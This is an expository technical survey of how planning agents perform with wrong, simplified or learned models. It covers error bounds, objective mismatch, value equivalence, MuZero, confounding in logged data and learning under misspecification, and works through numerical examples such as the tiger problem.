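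This bound depends only on the model's errors in states that the plan is likely to visit, whereas the general bounds given earlier use the largest error in any state. A plan that avoids states where the simplified model is inaccurate therefore gets a tighter bound.

Computing Δ requires the expensive model, but the designer can do this in advance:

1. Choose many states spread over the whole environment.
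2. In each, draw observations from both models and use them to estimate Δ.
3. Store the results.

During planning, the agent simulates taking an action in some state and averages the stored distances, giving more weight to states that the action is likely to reach. It adds up these averages along each simulated path, just as it adds up rewards, and never has to run the computationally demanding model.

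In one experiment, an agent has to pass through a gate at the bottom of a walled arena measuring 14 by 6 units. It doesn't know whether it started on the left or the right. Its position readings are accurate to about 0.3 units near six beacons at the top, but elsewhere the error is about 5 units. Near the beacons, the more computationally demanding model is a mixture of 1,126 bell curves, and the simplified one replaces them with a single curve. Away from the beacons, the two models are the same.

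Lev-Yehudi and colleagues found that planning took much less time with the simplified model, even though the agent also computed the bound. Δ averaged 0.083 where the models differed noticeably. Reaching the gate earns 100 points, so a plan that spends its first three steps near the beacons has a bound of about 0.083 × (114 + 113 + 112) = 28 points.

They also considered a cautious agent, which chooses the action with the highest forecast after subtracting the bound. In the first seven steps, its preferred action often differed from that of an agent using the forecast alone, and it tended to steer away from the beacons. This is a drawback, because the agent can find out where it is only at the beacons. Subtracting the bound penalises the simplified model's small error there without accounting for how useful the readings are. The experiment compared planning times and preferred actions, so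 it doesn't show which agent would collect more reward.

The full guarantee also covers the errors from representing beliefs by particles, and holds only with high probability. It is far from practical at this scale because its formula requires more than a billion particles to keep the particle error below 10 points over 15 steps, and the experiment used 250. The theorem also assumes that the particle filter never resamples its particles, but the agent in the experiment resampled them to keep its filter stable.

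### Compressing the history

An agent can also save computation by remembering less. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes an agent that chooses each action using a memory z, which it updates by a fixed rule after every action and observation. The memory might be the last few observations, one of a finite number of values, or the full belief. The update rule does not have to use a model of the environment.

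A memory is called an information state if it can be used to predict the next reward and its own next value as accurately as with the whole history. An agent loses no reward by planning with an information state instead of the whole history. The belief computed with the true model is an information state, and in the tiger problem so is the lead, which is simpler. A belief computed with the wrong accuracy is also an information state in that problem, because each lead produces a different belief. An overconfident agent therefore keeps all the information it needs, but it loses reward because it treats its belief as the true probability.

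In an approximate information state, both predictions may be slightly wrong. The planner uses a compressed model that predicts a reward r̂(z, a) and a distribution P̂ over the next memory. For every history h that leads to memory z, and every action a, it must satisfy

- |E[reward | h, a] − r̂(z, a)| ≤ ε
- TV( Pr(next z | h, a), P̂(next z | z, a) ) ≤ δ

With total variation on the scale from 0 to 1, Sinha and Mahajan's bound is then

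planning loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ε + γδ · span(V̂)],

where span(V̂) is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the compressed model assigns to any memory. For γ = 0.95 and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 2.3 if the span is 5, but 0.78 if the span is 1. As with the exact form of the simulation lemma, errors in predicting the next situation matter less when situations differ little in value.

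Many simplifications fit this description, including a grid over the possible beliefs. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for an agent that guards against the worst possible outcome instead of maximising its average reward. The paper's main construction divides the states into cells, and its learning experiment uses a toy problem.

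An agent with a smaller memory can make better decisions if it remembers more useful information. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers its last two reports since a door was opened, and opens a door when they agree. Its memory has seven possible values: no report, one report for either side, and four pairs. After hearing "left", "right" and "right", it opens a door even though "right" leads by only one report. It finds the safe door 95.2% of the time instead of 97.0%, and it loses 7.3. An agent that remembers only the lead, from −2 to 2, needs five values and loses nothing.

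The bound does not show which memory is better here, because its conditions apply to every history, including ones the agent never produces. If the counter stops at 2, then after eight reports of "left" followed by four of "right", it shows a lead of two for the right, although the tiger is almost certainly on the left. The predicted reward for opening the left-hand door is then wrong by 107 points. Errors like this raise the bound above 2,200, the largest loss possible, but the agent always opens a door long before they can occur.

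A compressed model can also depend on how the agent behaved while it collected its data. If an agent always listens ten times before opening a door, its last two reports are right 97.0% of the time when they agree. If it instead opens a door as soon as two successive reports agree, those two are right only 95.2% of the time, because some of the pairs follow a report for the other side. A planner that uses the first agent's data will expect to earn 6.7 points on average from opening a door, but the second agent earns only 4.8.

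Forgetting also changes what a good policy looks like. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of cells, each with one right action and one wrong one. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, and the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the cell's colour, which many cells share. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the best fixed rule that assigns one action to each colour has a discounted return of 7.3. An agent that ignores the colours and chooses each action by the time step gets 20. In another of their examples, the best fixed rule for an agent without memory chooses actions at random. A planner that treats the agent's memory as the true state assigns one action to each memory, so it finds neither the time-based policy nor the random one.

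### When a wrong model beats the right one

If the planner always finds the best policy for its model, no wrong model can do better than the true one. This no longer holds if the planner is flawed, because an error in the model can offset an error in the planner.

Karkus and colleagues demonstrated this with QMDP in randomly generated mazes. The robot has a map but doesn't know its position or orientation. It can move forward, turn left or right, or stay put, and it senses only the walls next to it. They changed some of the rewards in the robot's model by hand, planned with QMDP, and evaluated the resulting policy with the original rewards.

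| Rewards in the agent's model | Success rate | Average steps | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.2% | 54.1 | 1.09 |
| Staying put costs 20 times as much | 65.0% | 58.1 | 1.71 |
| Staying put costs 50 times as much, turning right 10 times | 93.0% | 71.4 | 4.96 |

With the correct rewards, the robot often got stuck. Suppose it is equally likely to be in either of two places. In one, turning left is worth 10 and turning right 8, and in the other these values are reversed. Either turn is worth 9 on average. QMDP might value staying put at 9.5, because it assumes that the robot will see where it is at the next step and can then choose the better turn. The robot therefore stays put, senses the same walls, learns nothing and makes the same choice again.

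A high penalty for staying put makes the robot move, and different penalties for the two turns break the tie between them. As the robot moves, it senses new walls and works out where it is. The false penalties make up for the fact that QMDP ignores the value of information.

The same repair works in the tiger problem with the option of doing nothing. If the model falsely subtracts 2 points for doing nothing, QMDP values that option at 188, less than the 189 for listening. The agent then listens until it has a lead of two and earns 19.4 instead of 0. A false penalty of half a point would be too small, because doing nothing would still be worth 189.5, more than listening.

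But the repair suits only one version of the problem. If the accuracy of listening is 0.70, no amount of listening is worthwhile, and the best policy is to do nothing. QMDP with the correct rewards follows that policy and earns 0. With the false penalty of 2 points, it listens, opens a door at a lead of three and earns −12.7. To choose a good penalty, the designer has to know the planner's errors and test the result with the true rewards.

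Karkus and colleagues also used a computer to find helpful model errors. Their QMDP-net is a neural network that contains a filter and a QMDP planner. Training adjusts its internal model so that the planner's choices match recorded demonstrations, whether or not the model matches the environment. The network succeeded in 98.0% of the mazes and 82.9% of runs in Hallway2. It outperformed the planner that had produced its demonstrations, ordinary QMDP with a correct model, because the researchers had kept only the successful demonstrations. When they included the failures, the network did no better than QMDP.

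A model fitted to one planner may suit another less well, even if the second planner is more thorough. QMDP computes its values in repeated rounds, and with a correct model, more rounds make them more accurate. Karkus and colleagues trained a network with 90 rounds on small grids and tested it on a map of a real building at MIT. It succeeded in 86.2% of runs with 90 rounds and 96.0% with 180, but only 91.4% with 450. The hand-made costs in the maze have a similar drawback. A right turn has ten times the cost of a left turn, so a planner that knew exactly where the robot was would make it turn left three times instead of right once.

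## Learned models: accurate prediction and good decisions

Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net's model through its planner, but most designers train a model to predict what will happen next and then give it to a planner that played no part in the training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the resulting problem "objective mismatch". Training selects the model that predicts best, which may not be the one that leads to the best actions.

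Models are usually trained to maximize log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If listening in the tiger problem has a true accuracy of 0.85, a model that assumes 0.70 scores −0.484 per report and a model that assumes 0.95 scores −0.493. Training would therefore select 0.70 over 0.95, even though, as shown earlier, assuming 0.70 leads to a planning loss of 10.7 and assuming 0.95 leads to none. The correct accuracy has the best score, −0.423, so this mismatch between score and planning loss would disappear if training always found the true model. The mismatch matters when data are scarce or the model is too simple to be right everywhere.

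### The cart and the half-cheetah

Lambert and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next state in two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged body called the half-cheetah run. They used the networks to plan with the cross-entropy method. They compared the log-likelihood of 1,000 cart models and 2,400 half-cheetah models with the reward each earned, averaged over ten trials.

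How closely a model's likelihood tracked reward depended on the data used to score the model. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to lead to higher reward. The relationship was weaker on data from the learning agent, and there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space. Scoring a model on the whole state space gives weight to many states that a good controller never visits.

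A second experiment tested the controller after every round of training on the cart task, with 50 models of each type. For the networks that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked at a very different time from the validation score, which was still slowly improving after 500 rounds. A designer who stopped training at the best validation score would therefore have missed the best controller. When the training data covered the whole state space, the error on states that the controller visits began to rise before the reward fell, so in a simple task that error could serve as a warning.

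In one test, Lambert and colleagues started with a cart model that gave a reward of 176 when used for planning. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. The two models produced similar plans except around one moment, when a small change in the prediction altered the outcome. The result shows that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to poor decisions, but because the search deliberately looked for such a model, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

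Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This improved performance when data were scarce, but performance fell when all the examples were too close to the path, because the model then couldn't handle small deviations. They acknowledge that the method is impractical for most problems because it requires the solution in advance.

### Why a good fit gives a weak guarantee

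Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the standard practice to the simulation lemma and quote a version of it for models trained on logged data. Let ε_M be the model's average error on the data, and let ε_π limit how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, both measured by relative entropy. For rewards between 0 and 1,

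|V(π; M̂) − V(π; M)| ≤ √2 · γ/(1 − γ)² · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π).

With γ = 0.95, the factor in front of the bracket is 537, although no two values can differ by more than 20. Even if the model fits the data perfectly, the bound is informative only if ε_π is below about 0.00035. Within that limit, a policy that chose between two equally likely actions could raise the probability of one of them only from 50% to about 51%. This is a worst case, like the earlier bounds, but it shows the problem with relying on the model's accuracy, which applies to the old behaviour when the agent is planning in order to behave differently.

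Wei and colleagues found 46 papers with proposed remedies and sorted them into four groups:

- Distribution correction adjusts for training data that come from an outdated policy or from the model itself.
- Control as inference treats learning the model and choosing the policy as one problem of probabilistic inference.
- Value equivalence looks for a model that gives the right values, whether or not it predicts the right states.
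- Differentiable planning trains the model through the planner, as in QMDP-net.

The inference approach can lead to a deliberately false model. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity, which never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return. The model that maximises it gives each possible run a probability proportional to the run's true probability times its reward. For example, if an action yields a reward of 3 or 1 with equal probability, this model gives the reward of 3 a probability of 0.75 and predicts an average reward of 2.5 instead of 2.

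The policy maximises log R + log(p/q) instead of using that forecast directly. Here R is the reward, p is the true probability of the outcome and q is the model's probability. In the example, this comes to log 2 for both outcomes, so the correction exactly removes the optimism. In practice p is unknown, so a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones estimates the ratio. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. In experiments, a method loosely based on this idea performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

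### Objective mismatch in newer systems

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) later found similar gaps in very different systems. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, they trained simulated robots to drive on a motorway and to take objects from a person. Models fitted to recordings of real people played the other drivers and the person. Standard measures of these models' realism did not consistently predict how well the trained robots performed, and the ranking of the models changed with how the researchers represented the movements. Robots trained with the exact behaviour used in the test sometimes performed worse than robots trained with different behaviour. That finding also reflects the limits of the learning algorithm, because a perfect one could not gain from training with the wrong behaviour.

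*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that ranking world models by the visual quality of their predicted videos repeats the same mistake. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studies the mismatch in LeWorldModel. This model predicts its own compressed representation of the next image, so even its training target is learned.

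Language agents can be trained by rewarding them for correctly predicting what they will observe next. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers replaced the correct observations with mismatched ones. The agents' predictions became significantly less accurate, but the agents still completed tasks much better than before training. A good part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than better prediction.

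### Models that only need the right values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how planners use a model. Many planners repeatedly update an estimate v of how much each state is worth:

new v(s) = average of [ R(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where the average is over the policy's actions a and the next states s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

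An agent can make the right decision even when its model's prediction is completely wrong. Suppose a lift always takes a robot to floor 2, but the robot's model predicts floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. The total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions is 1, the largest possible. If floors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the robot, the ride's expected value is 5 under both distributions. If staying put is worth 4, the robot correctly takes the lift.

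Now suppose the task changes and the floors are worth 0, 10 and 0. Under the model, the ride is worth 0, so the robot stays put and loses 6. If the values become 10, 0 and 10, the robot takes the lift expecting 10 and gets nothing. If the original values were instead reversed, to 10, 5 and 0, the model would still be good enough. Grimm and colleagues prove the general rule that a model that is right for some functions is also right for every weighted sum of them. For functions that are not such sums, the model may be wrong by any amount.

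Each additional value function allows fewer errors in the model. With ten states and known rewards, the transition probabilities for one action in one state contain nine free numbers, because the ten probabilities must sum to one. Each sufficiently different value function fixes one more of these numbers, so nine such functions rule out every model except the true one, provided the policies cover every action.

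Value equivalence is most useful when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may then give wrong values even though another model of the same size gives the right ones. In their experiments on navigation between four rooms, a ball-catching game and the cart task, all using data from random actions, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood. The advantage was largest for the smallest models. Before knowing the solution, the designer still has to choose which functions the model should get right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the theory further.

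### What MuZero's model can and can't evaluate

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known program of this kind. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, and the model's internal states need not resemble a board or a screen. MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules of the games it played.

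*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence. The researchers trained 30 agents each on the cart task and a lunar landing game, and 20 on the video game Breakout. All three environments were fully observable and deterministic. The model predicted rewards well over short horizons, but its errors grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for action sequences that the agent seldom chose. In the cart and lunar landing tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents found later. This is a serious limitation because the model is meant to help the agent improve its policy.

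MuZero normally uses a second network, the policy prior, to guide its search towards promising moves. He et al. removed the prior and evaluated plans by random play in the model, so that the results depended on the model alone. In the cart task, search without the prior worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true rules. In the other two tasks it failed completely. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in two tasks, but not in Breakout. The prior steers the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate, which partly protects the agent from the exploitation described earlier.

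These results show that training for value equivalence doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. They concern the basic form of MuZero, and He and colleagues warn against extending them to versions with additional training objectives.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

A value-equivalent model can leave out most of the environment. A theorem about general agents seems to imply the opposite. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that anyone who can question a sufficiently competent agent about enough goals can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. That proof covers agents that see the state and do not act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. The extended theorem still makes strong assumptions:

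- The environment has finitely many states and actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- A goal is a sequence of conditions on the true states and actions, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, with δ below one half.
- The agent has unlimited time, and later success counts as much as early success.

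The questioner estimates the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′ by offering the agent a choice of two goals. The first is met if s′ follows at most k of the next n times the agent takes a in s, and the second is met if s′ follows more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve. The questioner repeats this for different values of k. The k at which the agent's choice switches, divided by n, is the estimate of p.

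Cifuentes works through a case with p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2. The agent must favour "more than k" for every k up to 5, and "at most k" from 8 upwards. At 6 and 7, the two chances are so similar that it may favour either, so the estimate is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The general bound on the error is 0.23 for this case and 0.023 for n = 1,000, but the second figure holds only if the agent is competent at goals with 2,001 conditions. Cifuentes proves that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, such as a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures.

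Surprisingly, this works even when the agent can't see the state and may never find out where it is. These goals don't require the agent to know its state, or even to know that it has achieved them. After its first action, it can act completely at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually take a in s as often as necessary. The only knowledge it needs is p, which it uses to choose its first action.

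Cifuentes points out that the result requires goals stated in terms of the hidden states. If every state looks the same and the goals are stated only in terms of observations, an agent can be perfect without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the theorem, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

The theorem is consistent with value equivalence because it assumes competence at a huge range of goals. The robot with the wrong model of the lift is perfectly competent at its original task, but it doesn't meet this assumption. If someone asks it to choose between reaching floor 2 on the next ride and reaching another floor, it will choose the other floor and fail. Grimm and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that adding value functions eventually rules out every model except the true one.

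*General agents contain world models* concludes that general agents have to learn a world model. This is true in the sense that their choices contain the information in such a model. The proof doesn't show that an agent uses this information to simulate the future. Cifuentes's version of the proof recovers the transition rule but not the rule for the agent's observations.

### When an action reveals the hidden state

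Partial observability creates an error that no amount of logged data removes. Suppose a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An actor sees the state and chooses the matching action 90% of the time. A match pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing. On average, 1,000 logged choices look like this:

| | Actor chose 0 | Actor chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State was 0 | 450, each paid 1 | 50, paid nothing |
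| State was 1 | 50, paid nothing | 450, each paid 1 |

The log contains the actions and payments but not the states. The actor chose each action 500 times and received a payment 450 of those times, so a model fitted to the log predicts an average payment of 0.9 for either action. But an agent that can't see the state matches the state only half the time, whatever it does, and earns 0.5 on average.

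The model has confused what the action causes with what it reveals. In the log, action 1 is a sign that the state was probably 1, because the actor had seen it. When the blind agent chooses 1, its choice is no sign of anything. Causal theory writes do(a) for an action chosen independently of the hidden state. The two predictions are

- from the log: P(paid | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) P(paid | s, a) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
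- for the agent: P(paid | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) P(paid | s, a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The hidden state is a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and its result. If the log included the state, the model could learn P(paid | s, a) correctly regardless of why the actor chose each action.

The usual check, testing the model on held-out data, can't detect the error because the model accurately predicts new recordings of the same actor. This makes confounding an extreme form of objective mismatch. If the agent can also take a guaranteed payment of 0.6, it will gamble instead, expecting 0.9, and lose an average of 0.1 per gamble. Its own results would eventually correct the model, but slowly if it simply adds them to the log. After 1,000 gambles, the combined average is still 0.7, and it takes more than 3,000 for the average to fall below 0.6.

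### Modelling the actor's intention

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen to agents that learn from their own experience. To save computation, many models predict the result of a series of actions without predicting the observations in between. But the agent used those observations to choose its actions, so they become confounders. MuZero uses a model of this kind, although the problem doesn't arise in a fully observable, deterministic environment.

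In an example from Rezende and colleagues, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. A sensible agent hugs only the teddy bear, so a model that is trained on its experience but leaves out the type of bear predicts a reward of about 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. An agent that decided in advance to hug would average 0.25, and the best policy, which looks at the bear first, averages 0.5. If staying at home gives a reward of 0.6, an agent that plans with this model wrongly chooses the forest. Rezende and colleagues also mention a medical version, in which a model could learn that leaving the hospital makes patients healthier.

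They propose adding a variable z to the model, chosen so that whatever the agent has observed can affect its action only through z. One option is the action that the agent intended before a deliberate random element changed it. The method has three steps:

1. Record both the intended action z and the action a that the agent took.
2. Train the model to predict z, and to predict the result from z and a together.
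3. Evaluate an action by averaging over the intentions: P(paid | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) P(paid | z, a).

Suppose the actor in the earlier example always intends to match the state, but a random slip makes it take the other action 10% of the time. Because the intention always equals the state, the model learns that the reward is 1 if the action agrees with the intention and 0 otherwise. It also learns that each intention is equally likely. Its predicted reward for either action, averaged over the intentions, is 0.5, which is correct.

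The third step works only if the actor sometimes slips. If the actor instead misreads the state 10% of the time but always does what it intends, the intended action z and the actual action a never differ, so the log contains no evidence about what happens when they do. Rezende and colleagues therefore require some random exploration. Their remedy suits agents whose designers can record z, but recordings of human drivers or doctors seldom include what the person intended.

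In the forest problem with the option of staying at home, search with the ordinary model consistently chose the forest, while search with the corrected model solved the task. In a simplified Pac-Man, where all models were trained on data from the same policy, the ordinary model led to visibly lower rewards. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed randomly on the left or right, simulations with the corrected model found food about half the time, which is the correct rate, while those with the ordinary model were too optimistic. An analysis of 500 random policies for the forest problem showed that the ordinary model becomes more optimistic as the quality of the logged behaviour increases, so expert data, which designers usually prefer, can make this error worse.

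### Treating one's own guess as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study a related error, which they call self-delusion, in sequence models. These models learn to predict the next item in a series and can act by carrying out their own predictions. Suppose one has learned from the informed actor above. Without seeing the state, it chooses action 1 at random. It then treats this choice as if the informed actor had made it, and raises its belief in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

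The belief update in the first section avoids the error because it uses the action only to predict the next state and observation. A sequence model learns actions and observations as one series, so it does not separate them in this way.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. When the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best machine rather than a particular other one by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay divides those odds by 3, so the net effect is to double them, and the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, it settled on the wrong machine. When it learned only from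 the payments, and not from its own choices, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs are too few to measure how common the failure is.

Treating past actions as interventions removes the factor of 6. For a trained network, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. The network chooses an action and continues from the result, while an expert who knows the hidden state reveals what they would have done. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action, so the network learns what to do after its own uninformed choices.

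This requires an expert who can respond during training. With only recordings, the network may choose an action that differs from the recorded one, and the rest of the recording then no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the chosen action doesn't help, because the hidden state may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem and stressed that a larger dataset would not solve it without assumptions about the hidden variable.

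They apply the same argument to language models. People often write using information that their text doesn't contain. A model that has guessed a fact may then treat its own sentence as if an informed writer had written it, and build on it. The effect should be small when the conversation makes the hidden information clear, and larger when the conversation leaves it ambiguous. A newer, similar-looking result on latent world models has a different cause. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found actions that, according to the model, explained a recorded result better than the real action did, but that led farther from that result when carried out. That test kept the starting state fixed and varied only the action, so it doesn't measure confounding by a hidden state.

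### Usual experience and new behaviour

Even without confounding, a model of what normally happens may be uninformative about new behaviour. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of learned model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations for any series of actions. An agent model predicts actions for any series of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent acts in a particular environment.

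The example resembles the tiger problem. A hidden state is 0 or 1. One action resets it at random and the other holds it fixed, and after either action the agent receives a noisy reading of the state. An environment model has to allow for any number of holds in a row, and each further reading can produce a new belief, so the model needs infinitely many states. If a simple controller always resets, holds once or twice, and then resets again, the joint model of this routine needs only five states.

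Baltieri and colleagues also construct an environment model restricted to actions that the controller might take. It has the same five states plus a failure state, which it enters when given an action outside the routine. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. The joint model doesn't always determine the full environment model, and in this example it doesn't because the routine never produces a third hold. A small model can therefore predict the agent's experience perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether a third hold would be worthwhile.

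A neural network trained on the same experience has no failure state. For a third hold, it returns a prediction that looks like any other, and a planner may choose that action because of it. The designer can look for gaps in the data by checking which actions appear in each situation. That check wouldn't reveal the confounding in the earlier example, where the log contains 500 examples of each action.

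## Learning when none of the candidate models is true

An agent that keeps learning can replace a wrong model with a better one, but only if it considers the better one possible. If the true model is among its candidates and its observations can distinguish it from the others, the agent's average loss per step can shrink to zero. If every candidate is false, the agent can still grow more certain of one of them as it gathers data, until it is almost certain.

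### When the true model is among the candidates

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, study an agent that knows its reward function but has to learn the transition and observation rules. Its regret after N steps is N times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward it collected. The agent learns in episodes:

1. Try every action for a fixed number of steps.
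2. Estimate the POMDP from all the trials so far, using the frequencies of three successive observations.
3. Among the POMDPs within the margin of error, choose the one with the highest achievable average reward, and use it to recompute the belief from the whole history.
4. Follow the best policy for that POMDP, for a number of steps proportional to √k in episode k.

Xiong and colleagues prove that regret over N steps grows no faster than N^(2/3) · √(log N). The power of 2/3 comes from this schedule. In episode k, the estimates are off by about 1/√k for about √k steps, so every episode adds a similar loss and the total grows in proportion to K, the number of episodes. The trials take a number of steps proportional to K and the other phases take roughly K^(3/2), so K grows like N^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, the average loss per step falls like 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times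 as many steps.

The theorem assumes a planner that finds the best policy for any POMDP, and four properties of the environment:

- Every action can lead from any state to any other in one step.
- After every action, each observation is possible in at least one state.
- The table of transition probabilities for each action is invertible, so different beliefs always lead to different predictions.
- After every action, no state's observation probabilities are a weighted sum of those of the other states.

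The tiger problem has only the second property. Listening never moves the tiger. Opening a door resets the tiger's position independently of where it was, and gives the agent no information about the new position. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this problem, although an agent may still be able to learn it.

The first property also limits how much wrong estimates distort the belief. Xiong and colleagues bound the belief error by a multiple of the estimation error. This multiple doesn't grow over time, but it can be large. In their experiment, which had two states, two actions and two observations, the multiple for transition errors is 3,240, so the bound is informative only when the estimated transitions are correct to within about 0.0006. Regret still grew at about the predicted rate in 100 simulated runs. The best policy that uses only the latest observation lost a constant amount per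 step, even though its designer knew the true model.

Learning is faster if the agent already knows its sensor. Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2024), in *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting*, prove that regret then grows like √(N log N), so halving the average loss takes about four times as many steps. Their agent learns while following its current policy, without separate trials, but it must take every action with at least a minimum probability. They compare it with the best policy under the same restriction. They also require observations to reveal something about every state, which they measure by a number α that must be above zero. For a two-door sensor, α equals 2p − 1, the constant λ of Golowich and colleagues.

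### Why updating settles on the closest candidate

Suppose a sensor is right 75% of the time and the agent can later check each report, but it considers only two accuracies possible, 60% and 90%. A correct report multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A wrong report multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.4/0.1 = 4. After 100 reports, 75 of them right, the odds favour 60% by 4²⁵/1.5⁷⁵, or about 70 to 1.

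Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, derive the general rule by writing the odds as an exponential. The relative entropy of a candidate accuracy θ from the true accuracy p is

D(θ) = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

If the agent starts with equal odds, then after n typical reports the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ are about exp(n[D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)]). With enough reports, the belief therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smaller D, however small the difference. Here D is 0.050 nats for 60% and 0.092 nats for 90% (nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms), so the agent comes to favour 60%. Berk proved the general result in 1966. According to the summary in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025), the belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

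After 1,000 typical reports, the odds are more than 10¹⁸ to 1 in favour of 60%, even though 60% is false. Chance matters more with fewer reports. In over a quarter of runs of 100 reports, at least 78 are right, and the odds then favour 90%. After 1,000 reports, the odds favour 90% in about 4% of runs.

The table shows what each accuracy would mean in the tiger problem if the true accuracy were 0.75 and the discount factor 0.95.

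| Accuracy in the agent's model | Total variation distance | Relative entropy | Opens at a lead of | Earns | Planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 8 | −10.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.092 | 2 | −20.0 | 19.5 |

Both false candidates are equally far from the truth in total variation, and updating happens to lead to the less harmful one. It can also lead to the more harmful one, as in the earlier case where an accuracy of 0.70 had a higher log-likelihood than the harmless 0.95.

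If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the agent's belief may never settle on one. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and an agent that allows only a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the agent is almost certain of one candidate. But as the tosses continue, the majority keeps switching between heads and tails, and the candidate the agent favours switches with it.

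An agent with a false model can still learn what it needs to know. In an example from Ghosh, a quantity keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value at each step and then receives a random shock. The agent learns the correct fraction even though it wrongly assumes that the shocks follow a normal distribution.

### How actions affect what the agent learns

In the sensor example, the agent's actions don't change how often the sensor is right. More often, the policy determines which situations the agent encounters, and so which false model fits best. The new model then changes the policy. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe where this process can come to rest when the agent sees the state. Let T be the true transition rule and T_θ the rule in candidate θ. A policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it passes three steps:

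1. Follow the policy in the true environment and record m(s, a), the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s.
2. Score each candidate by K(θ) = Σ m(s, a) · D(s, a, θ), where D(s, a, θ) is the relative entropy of T_θ from T for that state and action. Choose a belief that gives probability only to candidates with the lowest score.
3. Average the candidates under this belief and check that the policy is optimal for the resulting transition rule.

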